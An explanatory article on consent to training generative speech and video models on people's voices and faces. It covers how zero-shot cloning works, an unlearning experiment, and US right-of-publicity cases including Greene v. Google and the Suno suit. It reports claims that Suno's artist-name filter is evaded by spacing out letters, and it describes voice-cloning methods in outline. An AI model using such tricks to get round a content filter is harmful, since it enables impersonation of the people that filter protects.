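# Consent to the use of voices and faces in training generative AI

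## How do speech and video models use recordings of people?

Generative speech and video models produce new audio or video, usually from a written instruction. Developers train a model on a very large collection of recordings, and the model adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until it can produce similar material. Much of the collection consists of real people talking or appearing on camera. Many trained models can also imitate a particular person chosen by the user. The result is a digital replica, a realistic computer-made copy of an identifiable person's voice or appearance.

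Training consent is a person's permission for a developer to train a model on recordings of them, and replication consent is their permission for a model to produce speech or images that pass as them. The way the models work makes these two permissions distinct, though they are easy to confuse because one recording can be used for both training and replication.

### How a speech model learns to continue a voice

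A text-to-speech model turns written text into spoken audio. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) describes older commercial systems as offering a small, fixed set of voices, which professional actors had recorded in studios. A company that wanted a new voice had to arrange for someone to record it, which gave the company an obvious opportunity to ask for consent.

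Current models do not need such a session. For example, Le, Vyas and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's Voicebox model on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks. They hid part of each recording and had the model fill in the missing part from the transcript and the remaining audio.

In training, a speech recogniser transcribes the words, and a second program marks when each speech sound occurs. The audio is converted into a spectrogram, in this case a table with 80 numbers for every hundredth of a second, each giving the energy in one frequency band. The training program then blanks out a stretch covering 70 to 100 per cent of the clip. In about three cases out of ten, it blanks out the whole clip.

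The model does not fill the gap in one go. Training mixes the real spectrogram, *x*, with random noise, *x*₀, in a proportion *t* between 0 and 1. Leaving out a tiny constant, the mixture is

*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)·*x*₀ + *t*·*x*

The model receives this mixture, the value of *t*, the audio that is still visible and the text. It predicts *x* − *x*₀, the direction from the noise to the real speech. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and true directions over the hidden part. To generate speech, the program starts from pure noise and moves in small steps along the predicted direction. By default, Voicebox runs the network 32 times for each piece of audio.

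This exercise teaches the model to imitate voices without any explicit instruction to do so. Suppose a man with a low voice and a Scottish accent reads a sentence for ten seconds in an echoing room, and the program hides the last eight seconds. The transcript supplies the missing words, but only the first two seconds of audio reveal the pitch, accent and echo. A model that filled every gap with the same average voice would be wrong on nearly every clip, so training rewards carrying over the qualities of the audible part. Le and colleagues also gave the model no speaker labels, so it has no list of known speakers to choose from and learns a general skill of continuing the voice it is given.

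Voice cloning uses that skill. The user supplies new text and a reference sample, which is a recording of the person to copy. The program joins the sample to a blank stretch of audio and the sample's transcript to the new text, then has the model fill the blank. Three seconds of reference audio were enough in the Voicebox tests. F5-TTS, an openly released model trained on the same kind of exercise (Chen, Niu and colleagues, *F5-TTS*, 2024), works the same way, then removes the reference portion from the result.

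Researchers call this zero-shot voice cloning because it copies a voice from a few seconds of audio with no further training on that speaker. King finds it the most common approach to new voices, at least in research publications. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) stress in *Do Not Mimic My Voice* that it works on people whose recordings were not in the training data. Leaving someone's recordings out therefore does not by itself stop a model from copying their voice. Voicebox can also generate speech without a sample, in a voice that varies with the random noise it starts from.

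*Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* (Fish Audio Team, 2026) describes another design for the same purpose. The model predicts audio piece by piece, much as a language model predicts words, with the reference audio placed ahead of the text. The team does not score the model on the reference audio during training, which keeps it from memorising the clip word for word. Voice conversion, a related technique, turns one person's speech into the same utterance in another person's voice.

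Some services also train briefly on recordings of the person whose voice they copy. *Alania-2* (2026), a report on a Turkish speech system, describes "professional clones" made from 80 seconds to several minutes of someone's speech. The system trains a small set of extra parameters on that speech, which takes 84 to 126 seconds on one graphics processor. It keeps them only if the result is clearly closer to the speaker than an instant clone made from a 20-second sample. Because the same recording is used both to train the system and as the voice to copy, the operator needs consent for both uses.

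### How researchers measure a copied voice

A speaker embedding is a list of numbers that a separate neural network, trained to tell speakers apart, computes from speech. Embeddings of the same speaker are closer together than embeddings of different speakers. Speaker similarity is the closeness of two embeddings, usually measured by their cosine, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries divided by the product of their vector lengths.

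Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If a real recording gives (3, 4) and a clone gives (4, 3), the products of matching entries add up to 12 + 12 = 24. Each list has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the similarity is 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. If a different speaker gives (4, −3), the products add up to 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity to the real recording is 0.

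Word error rate measures whether the generated speech is intelligible. A speech recogniser transcribes the audio, and the score is the share of words it gets wrong. If the text is "please send the parcel to my sister in Leeds tomorrow" and the recogniser writes "leads" for "Leeds", one word in ten is wrong and the rate is 10 per cent. Because the recogniser itself makes mistakes like this one, real recordings do not score zero either.

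In the main Voicebox test, real speech had a word error rate of 2.2 per cent, and different recordings of the same person had a similarity of 0.754. Voicebox scored 1.9 per cent and 0.662, while YourTTS, an earlier cloning model, scored 7.7 per cent and 0.337. Listeners who rated similarity on a five-point scale gave real speech 4.01 and Voicebox 3.71. In *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, Lee, Shin and Lee (2026) measured a similarity of 0.668 for F5-TTS on speakers from outside its training data.

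These numbers mean little without the score for real recordings. Scores from different measuring models cannot be compared, and scores also vary with the choice of test clips. Chen and colleagues list real speech at 0.754, 0.68 and 0.69 on three selections from the same collection of audiobook readings. A clone can also score higher than real recordings of the person. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the cosine by 100 and reports 73.8 for pairs of real recordings and 81.2 for its model's clones. This is probably because a clone copies the sound of one particular clip, while a person sounds different from day to day. The last stage of training also rewarded the model for scoring well on the same similarity measure, but its clones already scored 79.8 before that stage.

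Embeddings can also be used to clone a voice. Qwen3-TTS, a model from Alibaba, can clone a voice from three seconds of speech. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes two methods, one using an embedding and the other using a sample with its transcript. The second method preserves the speaker's rhythm and intonation better. ZONOS3-Mini, which runs in real time on a laptop or phone, can clone a voice from an embedding of 192 numbers alone. Its clones made this way scored 81.2, against 69.8 for clones made from the raw audio. Someone who deletes a recording but keeps the embedding can therefore still clone the voice.

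An embedding also holds information besides the speaker's identity. An earlier Zyphra model uses embeddings of 2,048 numbers, in which Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026) found traces of background noise, pauses and even the exact words spoken, as they report in *ZONOS2 Technical Report*. They used a statistical transformation to keep mainly the information that distinguishes one speaker from another. The better an embedding identifies someone, the closer it comes to a voiceprint, which several privacy laws regulate.

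### How a video model learns a face

Video models are trained in a similar way, with captions instead of transcripts. Developers cut long videos into single shots of a few seconds and have another model write a description of each one. In *Conditional Residual Prediction* (2026), a study of video training methods, every clip has a short, a medium and a long caption, and training alternates among them. The video model learns to turn noise into the clip, guided by the caption. A mechanism called cross-attention lets it use the relevant words for each region of the picture. These links between words and regions are precise enough that *EraseSAE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses them to mark where in the frame a named concept appears.

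A model trained on a clip captioned "a woman in a red coat crosses a bridge" learns a little from it about how faces, coats and bridges look in general. If many clips show the same face and the text beside them includes the same name, the model can learn to associate that name with that face.

A user can then generate a video of that person by typing their name. *VideoEraser* (2025) tested this with prompts that combined a celebrity's name with an action, and used a celebrity-recognition program to confirm who appeared. Wang and colleagues likewise observe that models trained on loosely curated data readily produce deepfakes of public figures. This depends on the model's training data, so it should work far better for film stars than for private citizens.

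A reference sample removes that limit. The user uploads a picture or short video of anyone, and a model built for the purpose generates new scenes with that person's face. To train such a model, developers pair each training clip with other images of the same person. *Vera* (2026) takes these images from other clips of the same source video, because a model given frames of the target clip may copy the background and pose. *Aura* (2026) cuts people out of the frame, alters their clothing and lighting, and uses face recognition to discard any picture that no longer matches. *Avatar V* (2026), which describes a system for making talking avatars, pairs clips that have similar faces but different backgrounds.

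The speech counterpart, *HeyGen Voice* (2026), matches speakers across different source videos in the same corpus and checks the matches for mistakes. These developers already group their recordings by person, even if not by name, so a request to find everything that shows one individual would require a kind of search they already run.

### How much material, and from where

The Voicebox and F5-TTS training sets look small compared with those of 2026. *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026) lists 1.5 million hours, with about 1.2 million from an internal Chinese and English collection and roughly 300,000 from open datasets. *GEPARD* (2026) is unusual in reporting the number of speakers, which is 1,675,752 across 68,833 hours. That averages about two and a half minutes per person, far more than a cloning system needs for a reference sample.

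| Source | Training material | Make-up |
|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues, Voicebox, 2023 | 60,000 hours | English audiobooks |
| Chen and colleagues, F5-TTS, 2024 | about 95,000 hours | Emilia, a public dataset; English and Chinese |
| *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*, January 2026 | over 5 million hours | 10 languages |
| *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report*, March 2026 | over 10 million hours, raw | about 80 languages and dialects |
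| *dots.tts Technical Report*, June 2026 | 1.5 million hours | mostly in-house |
| Clark and colleagues, ZONOS2, June 2026 | 6.2 million hours | public and web sources, mostly English |
| *GEPARD*, September 2026 | 68,833 hours | 19 sources |
| Clark and colleagues, ZONOS3-Mini, November 2026 | 6.1 million hours | public and private collections |
| *Conditional Residual Prediction*, October 2026 | about 15 million video clips | internal collection, 5–6 seconds each |

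The Fish Audio figure is for raw audio, and filtering can remove a lot of it, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Even so, ten million hours would take more than 1,100 years to play. The 15 million video clips total 21,000 to 25,000 hours and are a research subset. *Wan* (Wan Team, Alibaba, 2025) describes a training set of billions of images and videos for a large video model that anyone can download.

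Clark and colleagues and the Wan Team describe the sources of their training data in broad categories. For ZONOS2, Clark and colleagues list public speech datasets, podcasts, public-domain audiobooks, recorded conversations, speech gathered from the web and expressive character voices. The Wan Team name "internal copyrighted sources and publicly accessible data". Their filters discard blurred, overexposed and crowded footage, removing about half the material in the first pass. They keep interviews and people chatting to camera because the picture is good, but at a reduced rate because little moves. The process also crops out watermarks and logos, which removes a visible clue to where a clip came from. Filters like these measure the quality of a recording, which can't show whether the person in it consented.

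### Four acts, often by four different parties

Between someone speaking and a machine speaking as them lie four acts that may each need permission.

- **Recording.** The person may do it themselves, or a podcast host, a film crew, an audiobook publisher or a passer-by with a phone may do it.
- **Collecting.** A dataset compiler, or the developer's own data team, copies recordings, cuts them up, transcribes them and often groups them by speaker.
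- **Training.** The model's developer does this, and so does anyone who later adapts the model to a particular voice or face.
- **Producing a digital replica.** A user does this by typing a name or supplying a reference sample, on the developer's service or on their own computer.

A volunteer who reads old novels aloud for a free audiobook site has plainly agreed to the recording, but she may not know the people who put it in a dataset, train a model on it or use that model. She could be one of a million or more speakers in a training set without anyone ever copying her voice. A neighbour with a few seconds of her voicemail greeting could also clone her voice using a model that wasn't trained on her readings.

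Training consent has to be in place before the developer starts the training run, while replication consent matters each time someone uses the model to copy a person's voice or face, which may happen without the developer's involvement. Fish Audio, Zyphra and the Qwen and Wan teams have all released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control.

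## Does leaving a person out of the training data stop a model copying them?

Leaving a person out of the training data does almost nothing to stop a model copying their voice. Kim and colleagues tested this with the Voicebox model and LibriHeavy, a collection of about 50,000 hours of English audiobook readings by some 7,000 people. They randomly picked ten readers who had between 7 and 77 minutes of audio and set aside about five minutes of each one's speech for testing. They trained one model on everybody and another from scratch without the ten. Researchers call retraining without someone's data exact unlearning, and they usually treat it as the standard that faster ways of forgetting should match.

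They also tried fine-tuning, which needs less computing, by training the finished model further on data from everyone except the ten. Finally, they gave each model a three-second clip of a person's voice and had it speak new text.

| Model | Speaker similarity, the ten readers | Word error rate, the ten readers | Speaker similarity, people from a separate test collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone | 0.708 | 2.1% | 0.649 |
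| Retrained without the ten | 0.687 | 2.2% | 0.643 |
| Fine-tuned on everyone else | 0.675 | 2.3% | 0.658 |

For comparison, Kim and colleagues scored real recordings in the same way. Two recordings of the same person averaged 0.66, and recordings of two different people averaged 0.09. Retraining therefore moved the copies' scores about 3 per cent of the way from a good likeness to a different person's voice. The retrained model's copies still scored slightly higher than two real recordings of the same person.

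The original model copied the ten readers better than it copied people who appear nowhere in LibriHeavy (last column of the table). Most of that gap must come from the particular readers or the quality of their recordings, rather than from training on them, because about three-quarters of it remained after the retraining. In a separate test, the original model scored 0.678 when copying a speaker from outside its training data, which fits with the other results but covers only one person.

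The experiment covers ten readers, one language and one style of speech. Part of the fall from 0.708 to 0.687 could be chance, because each training run produces a slightly different model. Even with these limits, the results give little reason to think that staying out of a dataset protects a person from cloning.

### Why the retrained model still copies them

Voicebox can copy the voice of a person who was not in its training data, because it learns the general skill of continuing a voice and takes the voice itself from a reference sample.

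The ten readers supplied roughly 200 minutes of a 50,000-hour collection, less than 0.01 per cent. The model learned to copy voices just as well from the other 6,990 or so. If nearly everyone had refused, the result might have been different, because a model trained on very few voices would presumably copy new ones badly. Kim and colleagues did not test that.

Machine unlearning normally aims for a model that behaves as if it had never trained on the removed data. Even perfect unlearning of this kind would not protect the speakers here, because a model that never trained on their voices can still copy them. Methods that make a model refuse to copy a voice have to add a new behaviour, which is a different task from removing data.

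A second speech model with a different design gives similar results. In *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) tested StyleTTS2, which turns a reference clip into a compact description of speaking style and generates speech from it. Before they altered the model, its copying scores were 0.88 for people in its training data and 0.85 to 0.90 for people outside it. These scores are not comparable with those of Kim and colleagues.

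They did find that when they modified StyleTTS2 to stop it copying chosen speakers, the change worked slightly less well on people in the training data. They scored how well copies of blocked speakers could be separated from copies of everyone else, where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. With one blocked speaker, the best modification scored 0.95 for someone in the training data and 0.99 for someone outside it. With fifteen, the scores were 0.77 and 0.81. The differences are small, and the single-speaker result compares just two people, but they suggest that training on a person's recordings makes their voice slightly harder to block.

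### Faces: a name and a picture work differently

A model trained without pictures of someone should be unable to reproduce their face from a typed name, because a name can only bring up what the model learned in training. It may still be able to copy the face from an uploaded picture, because the picture supplies the face.

The evidence on names comes mainly from still-image models. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models with the names of 1,269 people with Wikipedia pages, from film stars to people whose pages get few views. It also tested a similar invented name for each person, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. A face recogniser compared the generated faces with a real photograph of the person. The resemblance tended to be closer for people whose pages had more views, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.53 depending on the model.

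The models made up plausible faces for unfamiliar names, based on what each name suggested about the person's background, and did the same for obscure real people. Alper and colleagues tried to tell real names from invented ones by checking how consistent the generated faces were, since a model that has learned a face tends to draw the same one each time. This worked about as well as guessing for the least famous tenth of the sample.

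Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many training pictures of a person an image model needs before it can produce their likeness from their name. They studied three versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model whose training data researchers can search. For 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, they counted the training pictures that showed the person's face and had their name in the caption. They then generated 1,000 images of each person and looked for the number of training pictures at which the resemblance jumped.

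The jump in similarity to the real person came at between 234 and 527 pictures, depending on the model and the group of people. Below that, similarity was mostly close to zero. The apparent exceptions were often people with two names. The actress Thandiwe Newton had only 172 pictures under that spelling, but the generated images resembled her fairly well, and a search for "Thandie Newton" turned up another 12,177 pictures. Group photos helped much less than photos of one person. Cacee Cobb appeared in 706 pictures but was alone in only six, and the model did not learn her face well.

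Verma and colleagues compared different people within finished models, so their study is not equivalent to the Kim experiment. They did not retrain a model without one person, which they estimated would cost about $10 million for a single threshold. The models they studied are also old, and their figures apply to pictures, not video. A video clip may show a face in hundreds of frames under one caption, and it is unclear whether that should count as one example or many. The threshold also does not hold when someone fine-tunes a model on a few pictures of one person, a common technique that they left out.

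A failed name prompt also doesn't prove that a person was absent from the training data. One celebrity in the *NAMESAKES* tests scored above 0.37 in the Stable Diffusion models and below 0.07 in the two Flux models, a rival family. Alper and colleagues report speculation among users that Flux's developers rewrote the captions or removed people's names. If so, the pictures may still be in the training data without the names attached.

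Leaving a person out of the training data is also harder than leaving out the files they own. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on photographs under Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse them. The model still draws Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader when asked for them by name. The most likely reason is that members of the public had photographed costumes, toys and statues. Similarly, an actor whose studio withholds every film may still appear in thousands of fans' photographs.

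The evidence on reference pictures is more direct, but it also has a gap. *Slot-ID* (Lai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds a component to the Wan video model that reads one or two seconds of someone's face and guides the generated video to match. The researchers tested it on people kept out of the component's training. The generated faces scored 0.729 for similarity to the reference, and more than 50 people rated the likeness at 3.84 out of 5 on average. However, the test clips came from YouTube, and the researchers had no way to check whether Wan's developers had trained on other footage of the same people.

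*VideoMaker* (2024), an older system, comes closer to separating copying from remembering. It reports a face similarity of 0.805 for celebrities and 0.697 for 16 portraits of people who were not celebrities. The portraits were recent uploads, chosen so that the model could not have trained on them. All five rival systems also scored lower on these portraits. So the models seem to copy famous faces partly from memory, and to copy unfamiliar faces less accurately but still recognisably. The sample is small, and the models may have trained on older online pictures of the same people.

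### What each permission protects

Refusing consent to training gives some protection against copying. For a person with hundreds of captioned pictures online, it could stop a model from producing their face when a user types their name, provided the developer also removes other people's pictures of them. This matters most with open-weight models. A company can block a name on its own website, but anyone who downloads the model can remove the block. If the person's face was never in the training data, users can't produce it by name unless they add it to the model themselves.

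Leaving a person out of the training data also protects against accidental copies. Researchers sometimes train face recognisers on generated faces of invented people to avoid using real ones. *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (2024) compared several collections of these faces with the photographs used to train the generators. For almost every synthetic face, a recogniser found a training photograph that it classified as the same person. The makers of one collection had already removed faces that were too close to the originals, but some matches remained. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) later checked more collections and found the problem most apparent in two. Some of these matches may be lookalikes, since a search through a very large set of photographs will usually find somebody similar. Still, real faces can evidently appear in the output without anyone asking for them. Replication consent is little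 help here, because the user does not know that there is a person to ask. This could also happen when a speech model invents a voice, but these tests covered only faces.

Speakers can sell their recordings to a developer before training, when the developer still needs them. But Kim and colleagues' results show that any one speaker has little bargaining power, because the model copied other people almost exactly as well without the ten readers (0.643) as with them (0.649). The model could not exist without its thousands of readers together, so a collective agreement, for example through a union, is a more realistic route to payment than individual refusals.

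Asking for consent to training also gives people a say over their own data. A person may object to a developer keeping and processing a recording of them even if the model never produces anything resembling them, for example because it is a private conversation or they do not want a company to hold their voiceprint.

Replication consent covers the remaining risk, which is the larger one for most people. Unlike consent to training, it can protect someone whose recordings no developer ever used. It also protects people who did agree to training. An audiobook reader who lets a company train on her voice has contributed to a model's general ability to produce speech, but she has not agreed to let the company's customers use a copy of her voice to read their advertisements.

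### Is either permission unnecessary?

Training consent does little to prevent zero-shot voice cloning, and a law or company that offered it as the remedy would mislead people. If a model copies people outside its training data about as well as people in it, as Kim and colleagues' results suggest, then asking millions of people for permission is expensive and prevents almost no cloning. This could be a reason to focus on controlling what models produce instead. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* takes this general position in its title. But consent still matters to people who want payment or whose private calls ended up in a dataset, and for names and memorised faces, the training data does affect what a model produces. Output controls also work only if whoever operates the model is willing to apply them.

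A ban on unauthorised copying, if it worked, would deal with most of the problem for someone worried only about impersonation. One view is that such a ban would make training consent unnecessary, because a model that never imitates anybody does no harm to the people it learned from. But training consent, where it works, acts before a copy exists, whereas a ban acts on a copy that has already been made, and the victim usually has to find it and trace the person responsible.

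A ban on copying would also not protect voice actors from losing work to new synthetic voices. A company could train a model on their audiobooks, generate a pleasant voice that belongs to nobody, and use it to narrate books the actors would otherwise have been paid to read.

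## What rights does a person have against a copy of their voice or face?

In most of the United States, a person can sue a company that uses their voice or face in an advertisement without permission. The claim rests on the right of publicity, the legal right to control commercial use of one's name, voice or likeness. It is the closest American law comes to a general rule requiring consent to copy a person's voice or face. There is no federal right of publicity. Each state has its own rules, made by its legislature, its judges or both, and most are older than generative AI. Tennessee rewrote its statute in 2024 to address AI, and Congress has considered a federal bill, but courts still decide cases mainly under the older law.

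### Where the right came from

In 1902 New York's highest court rejected a claim by Abigail Roberson, a young woman whose portrait a flour company had printed on 25,000 posters without asking her. The decision was unpopular, and a year later the legislature made it unlawful to use a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent.

Courts at first treated such cases as a matter of privacy and hurt feelings. That did not suit famous people, who wanted publicity and payment for it. The phrase "right of publicity" comes from a 1953 dispute between two chewing-gum companies, Haelan Laboratories and Topps, over photographs of baseball players. The federal appeals court in New York held that a player had a right in the publicity value of his photograph, separate from his privacy, and could sell it exclusively to one company. Because people could sell the right,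 it came to look like property, and many states let heirs inherit it. It lasts 40 years after death in New York, 50 in Illinois and 70 in California.

### What a claimant must show

Under California's judge-made law, a claimant has to show that the defendant used their identity, gained some advantage from it, had no consent and caused them harm. Section 3344 of the state's Civil Code also applies to anyone who knowingly uses another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products or in advertising. A successful claimant under this statute gets at least $750 even without proving a larger loss, so it is of some use to people who are not famous. The statute exempts news, public affairs, sports broadcasts and political campaigns.

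Other states protect different things, so two singers with the same complaint can have different rights depending on where they live. Illinois's statute covers any attribute that would identify a person to an ordinary viewer or listener, including voice. New York's statute also covers voice, and the voice actors suing the AI company Lovo have relied on it. The statutes in Florida and Massachusetts cover names and pictures but do not mention voices.

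The right of publicity also mostly covers commercial use. A man who clones his neighbour's voice from her voicemail greeting to trick her family out of money has probably committed fraud, but he is not using her voice to sell anything, so the right would give her little protection.

Free speech limits the right further. The US Supreme Court has ruled on the conflict only once, in a 1977 case about a television station that had broadcast Hugo Zacchini's entire human cannonball act. The court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech did not excuse the station.

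Lower courts have since worked out tests for more ordinary cases. California's Supreme Court adopted the best-known test in 2001, in a case about an artist who sold T-shirts with his charcoal drawing of the comedy act the Three Stooges. The court asked whether he had added significant creative elements of his own or had simply sold the comedians' likenesses. He lost because the drawing was a skilful but literal portrait. The video game company Electronic Arts lost the same argument in 2013 over football games whose players matched real college athletes in height, build and shirt number. A company that sells an exact voice clone would probably fail the test too, since a clone is meant to add nothing, while a comedian's exaggerated impression of a politician would probably pass.

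### Imitated voices: Midler and Waits

It is easy to see what an advertiser has taken when it uses a real photograph or recording, but an advertisement voiced by a hired imitator contains nothing that the imitated person made.

In the leading case, Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing in a car commercial in the mid-1980s, but she refused. The agency bought permission to use the song and hired Ula Hedwig, one of Midler's former backing singers, telling her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. Midler sued. In 1988 the federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, held that California's statute did not help Midler because the voice in the advertisement was Hedwig's. But it allowed her claim under judge-made law, holding that advertisers commit a wrong when they deliberately imitate the distinctive and widely known voice of a professional singer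 to sell a product. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

Four years later the same court applied the rule in a case brought by Tom Waits, a singer with a famously rough voice who had publicly refused to make commercials. Frito-Lay and its advertising agency had used a Waits impersonator in a radio advertisement for Doritos. The jury awarded him $375,000 in compensation for the imitation of his voice and $2 million in punitive damages. The appeals court upheld both awards, noting that the jury had to consider his voice and not his musical style, which anyone may copy.

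*Midler* and *Waits* established that a person can have rights in their voice even when nobody has used a recording of it. Their rule covers only widely known voices, so a company could imitate an audiobook reader with a few thousand listeners without breaking it. The requirement that the imitation be deliberate has become just as important now that a company can say its model, or an actor it hired, merely happens to sound like someone.

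### A radio host and Google's podcast voice

David Greene was a host of *Morning Edition*, a news programme on the American public radio network NPR, for nearly a decade. In September 2024 Google added a feature to its research tool NotebookLM that turns a user's documents into a conversation between two synthetic podcast hosts. In *Greene v. Google* (2026), a complaint filed in a California court that January, Greene's lawyers argue that the male host copies his voice. They bring two publicity claims, one under the statute and one under judge-made law, and also sue for unfair competition and unjust enrichment.

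Their best evidence is the reaction of listeners. Journalists and users of the product contacted Greene about the resemblance, and a writer for the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, said that one of the voices "sounded eerily like" him. They noticed it without being asked to compare the voices, but a few reactions do not show how most listeners would respond. Neither side has yet presented a proper listening survey.

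The lawyers also rely on a forensic company that compared the NotebookLM voice with recordings of Greene. It reported a confidence of 53 to 60 per cent on a scale from −100 to 100, and it treats anything above 50 as "relatively high" evidence that two samples come from the same speaker. Other NPR hosts' voices had little or no similarity to the synthetic voice, so it is less likely that the company was only detecting a public-radio manner of speaking. The company's chief executive concluded that Google had trained the model on Greene's voice.

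That conclusion goes too far, because a comparison of this kind can show that two voices are alike but not why. An actor who naturally sounds like Greene could produce the same score, and the comparison with other NPR hosts doesn't rule that out. Greene's lawyers also argue that his voice could not have appeared in the product unless it was in the training data. But Kim and colleagues' experiments show that a speech model can closely copy people whose recordings were never used to train it.

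Greene's case doesn't depend on whether Google trained its AI on his voice. His lawyers argue that Google made the host sound like him "regardless of the precise technical means used". The lawyer Vondran (2026) reports in *AI Voice Misappropriation Lawsuit Against Google Returns to California State Court* that Google says it hired a professional actor and based the host's voice on the actor's.

The first ruling concerned which court should hear the case. Google had moved it to federal court, arguing that Greene was really complaining about the copying of his broadcasts. The federal Copyright Act displaces state claims that duplicate copyright, so this argument could have ended the case as Greene had framed it. In July 2026 Judge Charles Breyer rejected the argument and sent the case back to state court (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion to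 Remand*, 2026).

Federal courts in the western states hold that copyright displaces a state claim only if the claim concerns the kind of thing copyright covers and asserts a right equivalent to copyright. Google had to show both, and Breyer rejected its argument on the first point without reaching the second. Copyright covers recordings and performances fixed in a recording. A voice is not fixed, because no recording contains the whole of it. Greene objected to what NotebookLM produces, and any copying of his broadcasts was only a way of producing it.

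Breyer contrasted this with two claims that courts had held were really copyright claims. In one, a singer objected to the use of a sample from her own record, and in the other, actors objected to the distribution of a film they had performed in. Google also pointed out that the *Midler* case involved a human impersonator. Breyer replied that the *Midler* rule covers imitation in general, and described Greene's claims as "just like those in Midler, but with AI rather than a voice actor".

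Breyer warned in a footnote that copyright would displace Greene's unfair-competition claim if it rested on the copying itself. The right of publicity therefore works best against a copy of a person, and is much less certain for objecting to the use of recordings in training. Greene had also argued in *David L. Greene Motion to Remand v. Google* (2026) that publicity claims require an appropriation of identity, which copyright claims do not, but Breyer did not need to decide that point.

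Back in the state court, Google filed a demurrer, which argues that the claimant has no legal case even if all the alleged facts are true. Coats (2026) reported on 29 October, in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*, that the judge had overruled it. The case can now proceed, but nobody has decided whether the voice resembles Greene's closely enough, or whether Google meant it to.

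Vondran expects the dispute to depend on whether listeners identify the voice as Greene's, whether Google used it knowingly and for a commercial purpose, and what harm the use caused. If Google's account is right, the voice belongs to the actor, just as the voice in the Ford commercial belonged to Hedwig. The *Midler* court held that the statute does not cover the use of a voice that is not the plaintiff's own, so Greene would need the judge-made rule and would have to show that Google set out to imitate him. Even if he wins, damages will be hard to calculate, because people use NotebookLM for many reasons besides the sound of one host.

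### Musicians' names and Suno

Greene objects to a particular voice, but four musicians suing Suno make a broader claim. Suno's software generates songs from written prompts. Jason Isbell, David Lowery, Guy Forsyth and Eduardo Calle filed the suit in federal court in Massachusetts on 31 August 2026, on behalf of themselves and other musicians. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2026) invokes the publicity laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico, along with Illinois's biometric privacy law.

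The musicians' lawyers argue that Suno built a product in which a musician's name works as a "retrieval key". A user who types only the name gets a song, a written description and a picture that all evoke the musician. The lawyers say their claims don't depend on showing that a song reproduces an existing recording. Typing "Ed Calle", the name under which Calle plays the saxophone, produced two Latin jazz songs, one with stabs of saxophone between the lines, and pictures of a saxophone under palm trees. Typing "Jon Langford", the name of a Welsh-born musician who mixes punk and country, produced a country song with a shouted punk chorus. Only some of the examples concern a voice. In one, the lawyers say, typing the name of the blues musician Buddy Guy produced a song whose singer had his tone, register and phrasing.

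Suno had said publicly that it does not use artists' names as a category of training data and that filters stop users from entering them as prompts. The musicians say the second statement is false. Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action* reports their further claims that users can get round the filter by putting spaces between the letters of a name, and that marketers paid by Suno have published tutorials on how to do it. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) reports that a spokesperson gave a slightly different explanation in November, saying that current models turn an artist's name into a general description of musical characteristics. Translating names in this way, rather than blocking them, would explain most of the published examples. If the software replaces "Ed Calle" with "Latin jazz, saxophone",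 the result will resemble Calle's music and that of many other saxophonists.

A simple test would be to have Suno generate one set of songs from the artist's name and another from the description it substitutes for the name, then use listeners or a speaker-recognition program to judge which set sounds more like the artist. If the two sets were equally close, the name would be acting as shorthand for a genre. If the songs made from the name were closer, the model would have to contain something specific to that person.

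Suno asked the judge to dismiss the case in early November. According to *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026), Suno argued that the user, not the company, chooses to type a name, that its training data has no field for artists' names, and that nobody owns a style. *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment* (Klein, 2026) reports Suno's further argument that using an artist's name to describe a style is protected speech. Suno also said that four musicians could not sue under the laws of states where none of them lived.

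The musicians responded by rewriting the complaint. On 24 November another 16 plaintiffs joined, including the country group The Chicks and the estates of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón and the soul singer Sam Moore. The living plaintiffs now come from ten more states, which addresses much of the objection about residence. The musicians now also challenge Suno's latest model, v6, which Suno says it trained from scratch on licensed music. They say that v6 still responds to their names, and that one song it made for "Willie Colón" included his name in the lyrics, with the accent.

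On 25 November Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion "in light of the amended complaint". Houghton presents this as keeping the case alive, which is true in a limited sense. The motion attacked a complaint that the musicians had since replaced, so the judge had nothing left to rule on. The order did not reject Suno's arguments about speech, style or the user's role, and Suno can make them again. No court has decided whether the state laws cover songs generated from a name, as FindLaw noted in September when it called the theory ambitious.

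The musicians have some support in older cases. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit let Vanna White, the hostess of the game show *Wheel of Fortune*, sue Samsung over an advertisement showing a robot in a wig and evening gown beside a game board. Samsung had used neither her name nor her face, but viewers could tell the robot was meant to be her. Judge Alex Kozinski objected that the decision made it unlawful to remind the public of a celebrity, and that culture depends on people being free to do that. His objection has more force against the musicians than against White, because a song in somebody's style has a stronger claim to free speech protection than an advertisement for video recorders. The musicians have a stronger case where Suno or its paid marketers used their names to attract customers, which is very close to what publicity law has always covered.

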